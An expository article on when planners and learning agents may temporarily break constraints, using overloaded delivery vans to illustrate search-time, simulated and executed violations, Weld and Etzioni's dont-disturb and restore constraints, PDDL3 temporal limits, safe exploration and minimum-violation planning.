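# Temporary constraint violation in planning and safe exploration

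## What it means to break a constraint temporarily

Many problems in planning, optimisation and machine learning come with constraints, which are conditions that an acceptable answer has to meet. For example, a van may carry only so much weight, and a robot arm may press only so hard. Whoever builds a planner or a learning agent can require it to satisfy every constraint at every step, or can let it break some along the way, provided that the final result satisfies them. Operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with problems such as routing and timetabling, has long used methods that allow temporary violations. Glover and Hao's *The Case for Strategic Oscillation* lists uses going back to 1977 of a search method that moves back and forth between answers that satisfy the constraints and answers that do not. Builders of robots and other learning systems also have to decide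 when to allow violations, but with more at stake, because their systems often try things out in the real world.

The example throughout is a delivery firm with a depot, a list of customers, and some vans that may each carry at most 1,000 kg. A program called the planner assigns customers to vans and puts the stops in order. Suppose it finds a route that puts 1,400 kg in one van. It could keep the route in memory briefly and use it to reach a better one. It could run the route in a driving simulator and record how a simulated van performs with the load. Or it could send the route to the depot, where people load the van and a driver takes it out. All three break the weight limit in some sense, and all three could be temporary, but only the last puts an overloaded van on a real road.

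### How a planner searches

The firm's task is a vehicle routing problem. *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (Vidal, 2020) gives the standard form: every route starts and ends at the depot, each customer gets one visit, no route's total demand exceeds the van's capacity, and the total distance is minimized. The weight limit is a *constraint*, and the total distance is the *objective*, the quantity to minimize. A set of routes is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint and *infeasible* if it breaks any of them. The *feasible set* contains all the feasible ones. Finding the best set of routes can be far harder than finding a feasible one, which is often fairly simple according to *A brief introduction to VRP*, part of the documentation for the open-source routing package PyVRP.

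There are too many possible routes to list, so a planner usually starts with one set of routes and changes it a little at a time. Each small change, such as moving a customer from one van to another, is a *search move*. When no available move improves the routes, the planner has reached a *local optimum*, which may be much worse than the *global optimum*, the best possible set of routes.

A weight limit can create a local optimum. Suppose one van carries 600 kg for a bakery and 400 kg for a school, and a second carries 600 kg for a garage and 400 kg for a clinic. The school is next to the garage and the clinic is next to the bakery, so both vans cross town unnecessarily. The planner can only move one customer at a time to the other van. Moving the school or the clinic puts 1,400 kg in one van, and moving the bakery or the garage puts 1,600 kg in one. A planner that rejects every overload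 stops here, but one that allows 1,400 kg for a single move can shift the school and then the clinic, which leaves 1,000 kg in each van and removes the need to cross town.

(With a move that exchanges two customers, the planner could swap the school and the clinic directly and never overload anything. Whether the search gets stuck depends on the moves as well as on the constraints.)

### Candidate, simulated and executed violations

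The 1,400 kg in that example is a *candidate violation*, meaning that the search holds a possible solution that breaks a constraint, but nobody simulates it or acts on it. Vidal's program produces these candidates deliberately. It adds a *penalty* to the objective, a term that grows with the excess load, and keeps a pool of infeasible solutions alongside its pool of feasible ones. When a solution is still infeasible after the local search, the program attempts a *repair* half the time. A repair is any procedure that turns an infeasible candidate into a feasible one. Here the program runs the local search again with penalties ten times as high. At the end, it returns the best feasible solution it has found.

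A planner can also discard an infeasible candidate immediately, and some planners either discard or temporarily keep candidates depending on which constraint they break. The planner for a fleet of sprayers in *Matheuristic for Vehicle Routing Problem with Multiple Synchronization Constraints* (2023) discards any schedule that exceeds a sprayer's permitted workload, but temporarily keeps schedules that break its rule against waiting.

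Some candidate violations could not happen to a real van. Many customers accept deliveries only within a time window, and a planner needs some way to score a route that gets there late. *Split Algorithm in Linear Time for the Vehicle Routing Problem* (Gibbons, Ventresca and Ombuki-Berman, 2026) uses "time warp" for this. If the van would reach the clinic at 10:20 and the window closes at 10:00, the program adds a penalty for twenty minutes, turns the van's clock back to 10:00, and works out the rest of the route from there. This is a sensible way to compare half-finished routes, although no driver could follow the resulting schedule.

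In a *simulated violation*, a plan enters a forbidden state inside a model, a simulator or a sandbox (a closed-off copy of a computer system). The simulated van leaves with 1,400 kg on board and takes longer to stop. As with a bare candidate, nobody gets hurt, but the firm also gets an estimate of what the overload leads to. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes a software system for running robots, notes that simulators are fast and safe but introduce artifacts, which are effects that don't occur in the real world. For example, if the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, the simulation will make the overloaded van look safer than it is.

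An *executed violation* occurs when the real system enters the forbidden state. The van is on the road, 400 kg too heavy.

Evidence that overloaded candidates lead to shorter routes, however good, does not justify sending out an overloaded van. The argument for tolerating an overloaded candidate is roughly that it does no harm while it exists, the planner can return to a saved solution at any time, and a check on the final answer stops the candidate from reaching the depot. None of this is true of a real van. An overloaded van needs more road to stop for as long as it is out, whatever the plan is for later. The morning's driving cannot be undone, and a check at the end of the day comes too late.

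The argument holds for a simulated violation, provided that the simulator is closed off from the outside world. If it places live orders with the depot, the violation is executed, not simulated, because something outside the computer has changed. Robotics makes the same distinction. In its account of monitoring, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a check before execution as one that works on proposed actions or routes that have had no physical effect, and usually accepts, rejects or ranks them.

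### Plans that break a limit midway

People also use "temporary violation" in a different sense, for a finished plan that breaks a constraint partway through its execution and satisfies it again by the end. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where each van is and what it is carrying. Even tiny problems have many states. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives the example of taking *n* parcels home from the post office. Each parcel is in one place or the other, which already makes 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, more than a million for twenty parcels. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

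*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) gives the usual definition, under which a plan is valid when each action's preconditions hold when that action occurs and the goals hold at the end. This definition does not restrict weight between stops unless someone has written the weight limit into the preconditions.

Suppose that on another day a van delivers and collects on the same trip. It leaves the depot with 900 kg of deliveries.

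| Stop | Delivers (kg) | Collects (kg) | Load on leaving (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | – | – | 900 |
| Hotel | 100 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Printer | 400 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Library | 400 | 100 | 800 |

The van starts at 900 kg and comes home at 800 kg. A planner that looks only at the start and the finish will pass this route, although the van is over its limit for two of the four legs. Gibbons and colleagues write the correct test as a condition on the heaviest point of the trip. In words, the load on leaving stop *z* is

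$$L(z) = \text{deliveries still on board} + \text{pickups collected so far},$$

and the route is feasible when the largest value of $L(z)$, counting departure from the depot, is no more than the capacity $Q$. Driving the same loop backwards fixes the problem. The load goes from 900 kg to 600, 400 and 800, and if the roads are equally long in both directions the trip costs nothing extra.

In the bakery example the overload occurred only during the search, but in the hotel example it is in the final plan. If the planner catches it and reverses the loop before the van leaves, the overload remains a candidate violation. If the firm sends the van out in the original order, it becomes an executed violation, and it will happen again each time a driver follows that plan. Even a planner that rejected every candidate that failed its test could produce this route, because the test didn't check the load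 at the point where the overload occurs.

The robot planner in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) includes a step for catching such plans before the robot moves. A separate model, the Safety Inspector, takes in an image of the scene, the constraints selected for the task and the proposed sequence of actions. It removes constraints that do not apply, adds missing ones, and returns the corrected list to the planner, which plans again. The inspector also drafts a corrected plan, but the robot does not execute it directly.

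Reaching the goal is poor evidence that the constraints held on the way. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in digital copies of their surroundings, therefore evaluates task success and safety separately, and records a safety failure if the robot breaks any applicable requirement at any point in the run. Some constraints, such as a rule that vans come home empty, need to hold only at the end, but whoever sets the constraint decides that, and it can't be inferred from the plan having finished well.

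### Systems that learn as they go

A plan fixes its actions in advance, whereas a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every state the system can be in. Part of a policy might be "If a van has less than 200 kg of room left, send it back to the depot." An *episode* is one run of a policy from start to finish, which for the firm could be one working day. A learning system runs a policy for one or more episodes, adjusts it based on the results, and runs it again.

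The route planner can calculate the length of a bad route without anyone driving it. A system that learns on real vans evaluates a policy by having the vans follow it, so the vans carry out even the bad policies it tries. Training in a simulator avoids this, but the results then depend on how accurate the simulator is.

The standard model for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward to maximise, a cost that measures what the designer wants to limit, and a ceiling on the expected total cost. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, write it as

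$$\max_{\theta} J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, and $J_R$ is the expected reward, such as the expected number of parcels that arrive on time. The cost $c_t$ could be 1 for each trip with an overloaded van and 0 otherwise. *T* is the number of steps in the episode, and *d* is the budget. The discount γ makes later costs count less if it is below 1 and equally if it is 1.

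The budget applies to an average. If *d* is two overloaded trips a day with no discount, a policy that overloads no vans on nine days out of ten and twenty on the tenth is within budget. Gao and colleagues point out that, in general, meeting an expected budget does not make each individual run safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a stricter formulation, which requires the constraint to hold in every state at every step, indefinitely. For the firm, that would mean no van is ever over 1,000 kg.

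Either kind of limit leaves open which policies it covers. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) separates two settings that it describes as commonly conflated. In *safe exploration* the constraints must hold throughout training, and in *safe convergence* only the final policy has to satisfy them. Safe convergence resembles the route planner's position, where only the answer that leaves the computer counts, and it suits training in simulation. On real vans every policy along the way counts. As *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) frames it, poor performance is tolerable while the system is learning, but safety has to hold in every episode. A dispatcher that wastes fuel in its first month is a nuisance, and one that overloads vans in its first month has already done the thing the firm wanted to prevent. (There are also several ways of adding up violations over many episodes,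 and they do not always agree.)

### What the decision turns on

Whether to allow a violation depends on what the firm gains from it, how much work it takes to check for, and how much harm it would do if a van actually carried it out.

Temporarily breaking a constraint can produce a better answer, or the same answer sooner. In the bakery example, two vans no longer cross town. It can also save work at the start. The search in PyVRP's *Understanding the implementation* begins from a random, infeasible set of routes and scores it with penalties, so nobody has to construct a feasible set first. But breaking a constraint doesn't always help. A planner with an exchange move would have solved the bakery problem without any overload, and a firm whose vans are half empty will rarely have the problem.

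The work needed to check a constraint varies a great deal. For a van that only delivers, the weight check is a single sum. If the van also collects, the planner has to track the load along the route. If the boxes must physically fit in the van as well, the planner has to work out how they are packed as the load changes, and *Dominance-Based Feasibility Inference for Packing-Constrained Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) points out that whether each pickup or delivery is possible then depends on all the earlier ones. A planner that stays feasible has to check its moves too, but a permissive planner also has to get back from infeasible candidates, and it relies more heavily on the last check before departure.

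Gao and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of harm together with its severity, and both depend on the kind of violation. An overloaded candidate harms nobody unless the last check misses it, so its likelihood of harm is roughly the chance of a miss. An executed violation carries risk as soon as the van leaves. Severity also depends on whether the harm can be repaired. A firm can weigh a fine for overloading against the fuel it saved. But Gao and colleagues note that robots can also cause irreversible harm, including injury to people. So can a heavy van whose brakes fail on a hill, and carrying lighter loads the next day would not undo the injury.

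## Deciding which constraints may be broken, for how long and by how much

A firm that lets its planner break constraints on the way to a goal has to distinguish violations that can be undone from those with lasting effects, and specify the distinction in a form that a program can check. For example, a driver who props open the depot gate can close it on the way out. But if the driver tapes a customer's alarm code to the gate, taking the note down later doesn't undo the disclosure, because anyone who walked past has already read it.

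Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed two kinds of constraint for this purpose. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm people, even under orders. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without making copies.

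### Constraints for every step and constraints for the end

The stricter kind is *dont-disturb*. Suppose a plan consists of actions $A_1$ to $A_n$. Let $W_0$ describe the world before the first action and $W_j$ the world after action $j$. Let $C$ be a condition with a blank in it, such as "file *f* is on tape", and let θ fill the blank with a particular file. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) when, for every step $j$ and every θ,

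$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ W_j \models C\theta.$$

The symbol ⊨ means that the condition holds in that state of the world. In words, whatever held at the start still holds after every action.

Because of the "if", the agent doesn't have to make *C* true and only has to avoid adding violations of its own. If a colleague's files are supposed to be private and one is already readable when the agent starts, the agent may leave that file alone as long as it exposes no others. The "if" also means that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Weld and Etzioni point out that for ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold over some period, no general procedure can decide whether a set of them is consistent.

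(The formula is slightly weaker than it looks. Suppose a van starts out overloaded, drops to 900 kg, and then collects enough to reach 1,400 kg. The limit didn't hold at the start, so the formula never applies. Weld and Etzioni also give an informal version, in which no action may make *C* false, and that version would forbid the last pickup. A firm that cares about the weight should use the informal version.)

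The looser kind is *restore*, for conditions that the agent may upset as long as it puts them right. With $G$ for the goal, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) when, for every θ,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ \left( W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta \right).$$

Only the final state $W_n$ matters. The second half makes an exception when the goal requires the condition to be false. Under restore(compressed(*f*)), an agent may uncompress old mail files to look for a message, but it has to compress them again unless the user asked for an uncompressed file.

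The agent refuses an order if it would have to violate a dont-disturb constraint to carry it out, because that constraint outranks the user's goal. A restore constraint ranks below the goal, so the agent carries out the order even if it has to leave a mess.

### What the planner does about a threatened violation

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions whose effects supply something the plan still needs. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint is "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, there is a violation whenever Q is also false. If a violation is possible, the planner has four responses:

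- *Disavow*: the effect was already true in the initial state, so the planner adds the action without further work.
- *Confront*: the harmful effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they are absent when the agent acts. If opening a warehouse door sets off the alarm only when the alarm is on, the planner has the agent switch it off first.
- *Evade*: the constraint offers an alternative, as "P or Q" does, and the planner arranges for the other half to be true once the action is over.
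- *Refuse*: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way.

Their disk-space example uses a constraint under which every file must either be on tape or still exist:

$$\text{dont-disturb}\left(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file})\right).$$

To reduce disk use, the agent considers deleting *paper.tex*. Deletion makes the second half of the constraint false for that file, so it breaks the constraint if *paper.tex* isn't on tape. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file existed at the start, and cannot confront it, because deletion removes the file in all circumstances. The remaining options are to evade the violation, by copying the file to tape before deleting it, or to refuse. With a working tape drive, the plan "archive, then delete" satisfies the constraint after each step. Without one, the planner has to find something else to delete, and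 if only valuable files would free enough space, the agent should refuse the request.

### Cleaning up afterwards

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first plans for the goal, obeying dont-disturb constraints but ignoring restore constraints. It then goes through the plan's actions, finds each restore condition that held at the start and that the plan upsets, and adds a clean-up goal for it. It tries to extend the plan to meet these goals, abandoning a goal only when it runs out of ways to meet it. The planner checks the clean-up actions in the same way, because wiping a counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor. In that case it can add an action to sweep the floor, or have the agent catch the crumbs.

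This procedure can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose a driver can get into a customer's yard either by cutting the lock or by fetching the key from the office. The first phase ignores damage, so it may well choose to cut the lock. The second phase then adds the goal "the lock is intact", finds no action that achieves it, and abandons the goal. Weld and Etzioni describe this failure with two unnamed actions, $A_x$ and $A_y$. They suggest returning to the first phase when clean-up fails, but the planner might then end up searching through every possible way of reaching the original goal.

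They report that the failure did not arise in the cases they investigated. They explain that most actions in a file system or a kitchen have an inverse, so the obvious plan to uncompress, print and compress again works. This is encouraging for file systems and kitchens, but they do not say how many cases they investigated. Their planner also makes three assumptions that do not hold in a busy depot: that the agent knows the full state of the world, that nobody else changes it, and that every action does exactly what its description predicts.

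In the disk example, choosing the wrong kind of constraint can make the planner lose a file even when it follows its procedure correctly. Suppose the user had written restore(isa(*f*, file)). The first phase deletes *paper.tex*. The second phase adds the goal "*paper.tex* exists" but then drops it because no action can bring the file back.

### Limits on how long

Restore doesn't limit how long a condition stays broken before the end of the plan. To set such a limit, the firm needs constraints on the whole sequence of states. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) added these to the third version of PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions, for the fifth competition. These constraints can appear in the general description of a domain as well as in a single problem, so planners can respect legal or safety rules that no physical law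 enforces.

The van from the hotel example shows how four of the constraints differ. It leaves the depot with 900 kg and carries 1,300, 1,100 and 800 kg after its three stops. A load is "legal" if it is at most 1,000 kg, and each stop counts as one step.

| Constraint | When a plan satisfies it | The hotel van |
|---|---|---|
| always (legal) | Every state is legal | Fails |
| at end (legal) | The last state is legal | Passes |
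| within 2 (legal) | Some state in the first two steps is legal | Passes, because the van leaves legally |
| always-within 2 (overloaded) (legal) | A legal state follows every overloaded one within two steps | Passes, but would fail with 1 in place of 2 |

"Within" is easy to misuse here because its deadline runs from the start of the plan, and a single legal state before the deadline satisfies it, whatever happens afterwards. The right constraint for "fix each overload within two steps" is always-within, whose deadline restarts with each violation. However, always-within doesn't limit the number of violations, so a van that is overloaded on every second leg all day satisfies it with a limit of one step.

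"At end" also differs from restore. It applies even if the condition was false at the start, and the goal doesn't override it.

### Short unsafe stretches between safe places

A limit of *k* steps is useful only if the agent can count on getting through them safely. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, studied this problem in two settings with events the agent does not control. In one, an underwater vehicle collects samples among passing ships, which destroy it if they reach its position. In the other, taken from the computer game Perestroika, an agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear.

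They call a state a dead end if the agent can never reach its goal from it, and *safe* if no sequence of outside events could lead from it to a dead end while the agent does nothing. An action is unsafe if it may lead to a state that isn't safe. The vehicle usually has to enter some unsafe states because the samples lie across the shipping lanes, so the planner limits the number of unsafe actions in a row to *d*. Each unsafe action uses one credit, no unsafe action is available at zero credits, and each safe action resets the total to *d*. The planner starts with *d* = 1 and raises it until it finds a plan or reaches a preset maximum.

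The cap keeps the safe states close together, but it doesn't make a crossing safe. Before the agent sets off, the program also checks that the next stretch will work whatever the ships do. It tracks every fact that an event could have changed by each step, and accepts the stretch only if every action would still be possible and the last state would be safe. In the smallest underwater problem, the vehicle needs five steps to cross one part of the ship's path and the ship needs eight to interfere, so the vehicle goes ahead. At another crossing the ship could get there in time, so the vehicle stops in a safe state, looks again, and finds a way around behind the ship. If no safe stretch exists, the vehicle waits.

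Chrpa and colleagues ran each of four methods 100 times on each of twelve problems, six per setting. The table gives the lowest and highest number of successful runs on any one problem.

| Method | Underwater vehicle | Shrinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98 | 1–24 |
| Replan after every event | 47–93 | 0–15 |
| Head for the nearest safe state when danger is close | 80–100 | 83–100 |
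| Cap unsafe actions and check each stretch | 100 | 100 |

The capped method was also fast on the platforms. On the fifth platform problem, it spent 2.2 seconds planning and needed 58 actions on average, compared with 21.5 seconds and 153 actions for the method that heads for safety when danger is close. On the hardest underwater problem, it was slower, at 7.0 seconds compared with 2.7, because it had to raise *d* to 3 before finding an initial plan.

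These results are strong, but the researchers designed both settings themselves. The capped method combines the cap with the check, and no run used either alone, so the results don't show how much the cap contributed. The method also needs an expert to specify which states are safe, and it can be too cautious. Faced with three shrinking platforms in a row, the agent stays on solid ground forever, because the last platform may vanish under it and no fixed sequence of moves is certain to work. An agent that could step onto the first platform, look, and step back if necessary would eventually get across.

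### Limits on total time

Some harms build up over a day even if each episode is short, so a limit on each episode doesn't control the total. Suppose the firm delivers chilled food that should stay at or below 5°C. The load warms up whenever the driver opens the doors, and ten short warm spells could matter as much as one long one.

Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, defined a measure for this. Let $K$ be the set of allowed states, here all those at or below 5°C. From a starting state $x_0$, the system can follow various trajectories $x(t)$, depending on what the driver does. The *time of crisis* is the least total time that any of them spends outside $K$:

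$$T(x_0) = \min_{x(\cdot)} \int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}\left[x(t) \notin K\right] dt.$$

The term in bold is 1 while the food is too warm and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the warm minutes. If three deliveries each cause four warm minutes, the total is twelve. If the driver can serve two neighbouring customers with one door opening, the total might drop to nine. If no other route does better, *T* is nine, and no plan can meet a budget of eight minutes.

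Their main result recasts this as the problem of never leaving an allowed set in a space with one more dimension. The extra dimension can be pictured as a timer in the van that starts at *y* minutes and runs down only while the food is too warm. The van can keep the timer from ever going below zero exactly when $T(x_0) \le y$. Chrpa and colleagues' credits resemble this timer, but every safe action refills them, so they limit each unsafe stretch rather than the total unsafe time.

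The term inside the integral jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of $K$. Pfeiffer and Bayen (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, treat this jump as an essential feature of the problem, and Bayen and Rapaport, in *About the minimal time crisis problem*, study a smoothed approximation. In the food example, the jump means that a minute at 5.1°C counts as much as a minute at 15°C.

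Minimizing time outside $K$ can also conflict with returning to lasting safety as fast as possible. If the van's cooling unit fails, the driver can go straight to the garage and arrive after twenty minutes, with the food warm the whole way, or stop at a cold store and arrive after forty minutes, with the food warm for only twelve. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* compares these two aims in a predator-prey model where the controller sets the predators' death rate. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can stay inside $K$ forever, so a van at 4°C with a broken cooling unit is inside $K$ but outside the kernel.

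### When every plan breaks something

Sometimes a limit can't be set in advance, because every plan that reaches the goal breaks some rule. The planner then needs a way to compare violations.

In PDDL3, a valid plan may break constraints called *preferences*, but it incurs a penalty for each one. In an example from Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (2006), three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and third has a penalty of 11, and a plan that breaks the second and third has a penalty of 6, so the second plan is better. PDDL3 counts broken preferences but ignores how badly a plan breaks them. If the preference is that a van always stays within its legal weight limit, being 1 kg over for one leg incurs the same penalty as being 400 kg over all day.

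*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) uses a similar all-or-nothing score. A robot earns a reward for each rule that its whole path satisfies, and the planner maximises the total. The introduction mentions a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle. Under this score, the car loses the reward for "never leave the lane" as soon as it leaves, and going back does not recover any of that reward.

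Measuring time fixes this. Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, proposed an algorithm that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest time. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the idea to continuous motion. Their measure amounts to asking how much of the trip someone would have to cut out for the rest to obey the rule. For a rule *A* with weight $w_A$, the "level of unsafety" of a path *x* is

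$$\lambda(x, A) = \min_I \sum_{i \in I} d_i \, w_A,$$

where *I* is a set of segments whose removal leaves a path that obeys *A*, and $d_i$ is the duration of segment *i*. The planner adds up these levels within each priority class and compares classes in order. Among all paths that reach the destination, it picks one with the least violation in the top class, breaks ties with the next class, and so on. Only paths that tie on every class compete on travel time.

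Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road to the clinic. The firm ranks "stay off the pavement" above "stay in the correct lane", and the van has three ways through.

| Route | Steps on the pavement | Steps in the wrong lane | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the kerb | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Around the tree | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Through the back streets | 0 | 4 | 31 |

The planner takes the back streets. It rejects the kerb route because that involves two steps on the pavement, then chooses four steps in the wrong lane over six, although the trip takes twice as long. It would choose a fully legal detour of 500 steps over all three routes. With a ranking, no saving on a lower-ranked criterion can justify violating a higher-ranked constraint, whereas with weights a large enough saving can.

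Tůmová (2013), in *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning*, tested a planner of this type on a simulated town with 240 cells. With no obstacles, it found a trip of 20 cells that broke no rules. But when two obstacles stand close together, minimising the time in the wrong lane makes the car return to its lane between them, only to leave it again. Tůmová therefore added a rule that a car returning to the correct lane must stay there for at least four steps. Staying for only one, two or three steps adds a penalty of 3, 6 or 9 points, while each step in the wrong lane adds 1. If the gap between the obstacles is two steps long, returning adds 6 points and staying out adds 2, so the car stays out. She also distinguishes rules against *staying* in the left lane, where the penalty should depend on the length of the stretch, from rules against *entering* it, where it shouldn't.

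Unlike Weld and Etzioni's approach, minimum-violation planning puts the goal above every rule in the ranking. If the only way to the clinic runs along the pavement, the van drives there. A rule that has no exceptions must therefore stay out of the ranking. Reyes Castro and colleagues give the example of a car that may leave the right lane when something blocks it but must always avoid collisions. A programmer can enforce the second part by deleting every colliding state before planning starts. The option of declining the job must also come from outside the ranking, for example from a person who decides that the delivery can wait. Waiting isn't always possible, since aircraft that are already in the air can't wait for long. *Minimum-Violation Traffic Management for Urban Air Mobility* (2021) deals with hubs that direct aircraft between landing sites, and observes that a hub cannot always guarantee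 every safety constraint.

### Removing obstacles or moving them

Robot planners can also count how many constraints a path breaks. *Minimum constraint removal* looks for the smallest set of obstacles whose removal would open a path:

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that some path from start to goal avoids every obstacle outside } S.$$

*A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* (Erickson and LaValle, 2013) mentions two uses for minimum constraint removal: rough ground that a vehicle can cross with a penalty, and doors that a robot can open if necessary. *Tradeoffs in the Computation of Minimum Constraint Removal Paths for Manipulation Planning* (Krontiris and Bekris, 2017) applies it to a robot that has to clear movable objects to reach a target.

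Suppose a robot arm in the depot has to fetch a parcel from a crowded shelf. Two small boxes block it from the front and one heavy crate blocks it from the side. The smallest removal set contains only the crate, so the planner chooses that. It counts each obstacle once, no matter how far or how often the arm would pass through it.

The crate may be a poor choice if it would have to move a metre, while the arm could get in from the front by pushing each of the two small boxes 5 cm. Hauser (2013), in *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning*, minimises the amount by which obstacles have to move, which favours moving the boxes because they move 10 cm in total and the crate moves 100 cm. Neither objective includes the weight of the crate or the contents of the boxes unless someone adds them, and neither distinguishes a door from a load-bearing wall unless someone marks the wall as fixed.

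### Choosing a permission

To choose a permission, the firm can ask what harm would remain if the broken condition became true again. If the driver closes the gate before anyone gets in, no harm remains, and a restore constraint is enough. If a stranger has read the alarm code, or a falling crate has injured someone, restoring the condition doesn't undo the harm, so those conditions need dont-disturb. If the remaining harm depends on how long the condition was broken, the firm has to find out whether it grows with the length of each continuous violation or with the total time.

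| Permission | What the plan must do | What it leaves unlimited | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Keep the condition true after every action | Violations that existed at the start, in Weld and Etzioni's version | The alarm code stays secret |
| At the end | Make the condition true again by the last action | The length and size of the violation before then | The depot gate is closed |
| Within *k* steps | End each violation within *k* steps | The number of violations | A vehicle crosses a shipping lane |
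| Total budget | Keep the summed time outside the allowed set under a limit | The length of any one stretch, up to the whole budget | Chilled food warms up during deliveries |
| Least possible | Break no more than any other plan that reaches the goal | Everything, if the goal requires it | A fallen tree blocks the road |

The firm can combine these permissions. It could allow chilled food to be warm for up to thirty minutes a day, with no more than ten minutes in a row, and never above 8°C. The temperature cap limits the size of the violation, which most of the permissions in the table ignore. Such a cap is most important for "least possible", because that permission has no upper limit by itself.

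The wording of the condition matters as much as the permission to break it. If the firm writes restore("no note on the gate"), the driver can satisfy it by taking the note down, even though the stranger still knows the code. With dont-disturb("only staff and the customer know the code"), the planner would have to reject leaving the note at all.

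## Testing whether staying feasible holds the search back

A firm may be happy for its planner to hold overloaded routes in memory and still doubt that this leads to better routes. The case for candidate violations rests on three premises:

1. Feasible moves aren't enough. A planner that only steps from one feasible solution to another gets stuck at a poor local optimum, or cannot reach the best solution at all.
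2. Some route through infeasible candidates gives better guidance, in that the planner's scores along it point towards a good solution.
3. The planner can find its way back to a feasible solution in reasonable time.

The argument needs all of its premises to hold, and each holds for only some problems. Allowing overloads does not help a planner that can already reach the best routes without them, or one that cannot get back to feasible routes afterward and so has no usable plan to send to the depot.

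### A contract that needs four drivers

Glover and Hao built a problem in which staying feasible looks harmless and isn't. It works for any number of variables *n*, and with *n* = 5 it is small enough to follow by hand:

$$\text{maximise } 5x_1 - (x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \ge 4x_1.$$

Each variable is 0 or 1, and a move flips one of them. Suppose the delivery firm can sign a contract that pays £5,000 a week but needs four extra drivers, who cost £1,000 a week each and have no other work. Then $x_1$ is 1 if the firm signs, and each of the other four variables is 1 if it hires the corresponding driver. The best plan is to sign and hire all four, for a profit of £1,000 a week. The next best is to do nothing.

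Starting from nothing, the planner can hire the drivers first, which keeps every step feasible, or sign first, which violates the constraint until the last driver arrives.

| Flips so far | Profit if drivers come first (£1,000s) | Profit if the contract comes first (£1,000s) | Drivers missing if the contract comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
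| 4 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both routes take five flips, so breaking the constraint doesn't shorten the route, but it does change the information the planner has along the way. If the planner hires first, each new driver makes the plan worse, and until it has hired all four, the only feasible improvement is to let one go. A planner that follows improvements therefore returns to doing nothing. If it signs first, each hire after that still lowers the profit, but it also reduces the number of missing drivers, which the planner can use as a guide.

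In this problem, a feasible path connects every pair of feasible solutions. A planner that never breaks the constraint can therefore reach the best plan, and it misses that plan only because every score along the path leads it away.

### A rule for crossing the boundary

Glover and Hao give a simple version of strategic oscillation, a method that moves back and forth between feasible and infeasible solutions. They define the "best" move as the one that raises the objective most or, if no move raises it, lowers it least.

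- If the current solution is feasible and some move leads to a better feasible solution, take the best such move.
- If it is feasible and no such move exists, take the best move of all, even if the result is infeasible.
- If it is infeasible and some moves reduce the violation, take the best of those.
- If it is infeasible and no move reduces the violation, take one that increases it least.

From "do nothing", no feasible move helps, so the planner takes the best move, feasible or not, and signs the contract. It is now four drivers short. Hiring one would reduce the violation to three and cost £1,000. Cancelling the contract would reduce it to zero but cost £5,000. Under the rule, the planner chooses by profit, so it hires a driver and keeps hiring until it reaches the best plan.

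If the planner instead chose the move that reduced the violation most, it would immediately cancel the contract, return to "do nothing", sign again, and repeat this forever. Allowing the planner to enter infeasible states therefore helps only if it also has a way to choose moves there that don't simply undo the last one.

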